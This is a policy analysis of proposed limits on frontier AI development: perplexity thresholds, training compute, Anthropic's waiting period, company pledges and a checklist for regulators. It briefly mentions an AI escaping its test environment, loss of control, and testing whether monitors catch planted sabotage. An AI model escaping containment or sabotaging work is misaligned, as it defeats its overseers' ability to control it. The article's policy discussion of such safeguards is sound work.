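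Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, followed OpenAI's example and reported that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, roughly the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, and OpenAI gave Microsoft permission to use the text. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested bits per byte for comparisons between other companies, which would also need a different test text. Two developers can therefore compare scores if they cooperate closely, but it is much less clear that OpenAI would give its code to a Chinese rival, or that the rival would trust a result on text OpenAI had chosen.

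PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove accuracy. That criticizes the metric but doesn't address the proposed limits. Anthropic says it prefers tests of capabilities, according to Mowshowitz, but it hasn't named a specific alternative. He called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores. Anthropic may have had a legal reason to wait, because it listed its shares on 19 November and securities law restricts what it can disclose until 14 December.

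### Promises to slow down

Companies and governments had been discussing limits for most of 2026 without settling on a measure. In February Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This makes the company's caution depend on how close its rivals are, which is hard for Anthropic to know and even harder for an outsider to check.

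Four months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. On 12 September he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. But Anthropic soon considered releasing a new model to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. Nobody could say whether this broke Amodei's promise to slow down, because he hadn't specified a pace in the essay.

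Governments then took up the word "superintelligence" without agreeing on it. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. China said only that it valued Washington's use of it, and its statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The name hardly matters for reporting incidents, since two countries can tell each other about an AI that has escaped its test environment without deciding how intelligent it is. It would matter a lot if the talks set limits, because a limit on superintelligence might not apply to any existing model, while a limit on AI could apply to thousands.

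On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it has no threshold that stops a company and no penalty for ignoring the auditor. Altman later presented the perplexity proposal as a way to develop the safety standards that the accord called for. Such a standard would help an auditor, because the phrase "internal controls" alone gives an auditor very little to check.

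In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes a second measure, an experimental 14-day wait after Anthropic trains any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the company won't use the new model for research that makes future models more capable.

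A waiting period is easy to apply as a rule because anyone can count days, but the wait may not slow research much. If a new model makes research 50 percent faster than the old one, Anthropic could do in 14 days with the old model what would have taken just over nine with the new one, so it would lose less than five days. Amodei also wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. On the same assumption, a 90-day wait would set a developer back a more substantial 30 days.

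Anthropic also interprets the rule's terms for itself, including whether a model "advances the frontier". Safety research is exempt, even though a method that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it more useful. Tech Trenches adds that outsiders cannot check the six-week delay because they never saw the original schedule. The author still believes there was a delay, because Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off pretraining by more than a month, and lying to investors carries legal risks.

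Amodei's proposals for legislation would deal with some of this. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. Evaluators inside the companies would have the same access as employees. These are good ways to apply a threshold, but somebody still has to specify which test result makes a model too dangerous.

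A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own. In it, OpenAI proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The company describes perplexity as "our closest approximation of model IQ" and suggests that the first threshold should depend on how well people can monitor the models. The essay includes no number for any of the limits.

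Perplexity is also an awkward measure for a limit defined relative to people. An IQ score compares one person with others who took the same test, but people don't normally assign probabilities to the next token in OpenAI's code. A score of 0.70 therefore doesn't measure how far ahead of people a model is. OpenAI would have to combine perplexity with tests that people also take, or compare what people can do with and without the model. OpenAI does say that developers should use perplexity alongside other evaluations, but until it names them, a company could agree with the whole essay without changing what it plans to build.

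### A checklist

Anyone drafting a threshold can test it with five questions. The table applies them to compute, perplexity and Anthropic's waiting period.

| Question | Training compute | Perplexity | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone measure it before the danger? | Yes, from the training plan | During pretraining, but it misses later gains | The wait starts only after training |
| Can developers compare results? | Yes, if they count the same stages | Only per byte and on the same text | Yes for the days, no for what "advances the frontier" |
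| Is it hard to game? | Partly; a developer can use better algorithms or spend more on running the model | Partly; a developer can make predictions worse on purpose | No, because the company decides which research is exempt |
| Can outsiders check it? | Yes, with access to data centres and records | Yes, with access to the model and a secret test text | Only with evaluators inside the company |
| Does crossing it have a stated consequence? | Yes, in the EU and California | Developers would stop, but nobody has set the limit or the milestone | Yes, but only for research on more capable models |

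None of the three gets a clear yes to all five questions. A rule could combine measures so that one makes up for another's weakness. For instance, a developer planning a training run above 10^24 operations would have to register it and let an evaluator measure perplexity per byte during pretraining. If perplexity fell below a published value, the developer would pause the run while the evaluator tested the model for specific dangerous abilities, such as breaking into power stations. The developer could continue only after the model passed those tests and the developer showed that its monitors could catch planted sabotage. The evaluator would repeat the tests after post-training, because reasoning can make a model far more capable without changing its perplexity.

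The first published value would be partly a guess. If the drafters believe Pachocki's forecast of new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, they should set the pause well before that range, perhaps at 0.73 on OpenAI's current test, and convert that value to bits per byte for other developers. They would also need to decide who may change the number and how quickly. A legislature that takes two years to amend a law would be too slow if better training methods arrive in 2027. But if a regulator can change the number at any time, companies have a reason to keep lobbying it.
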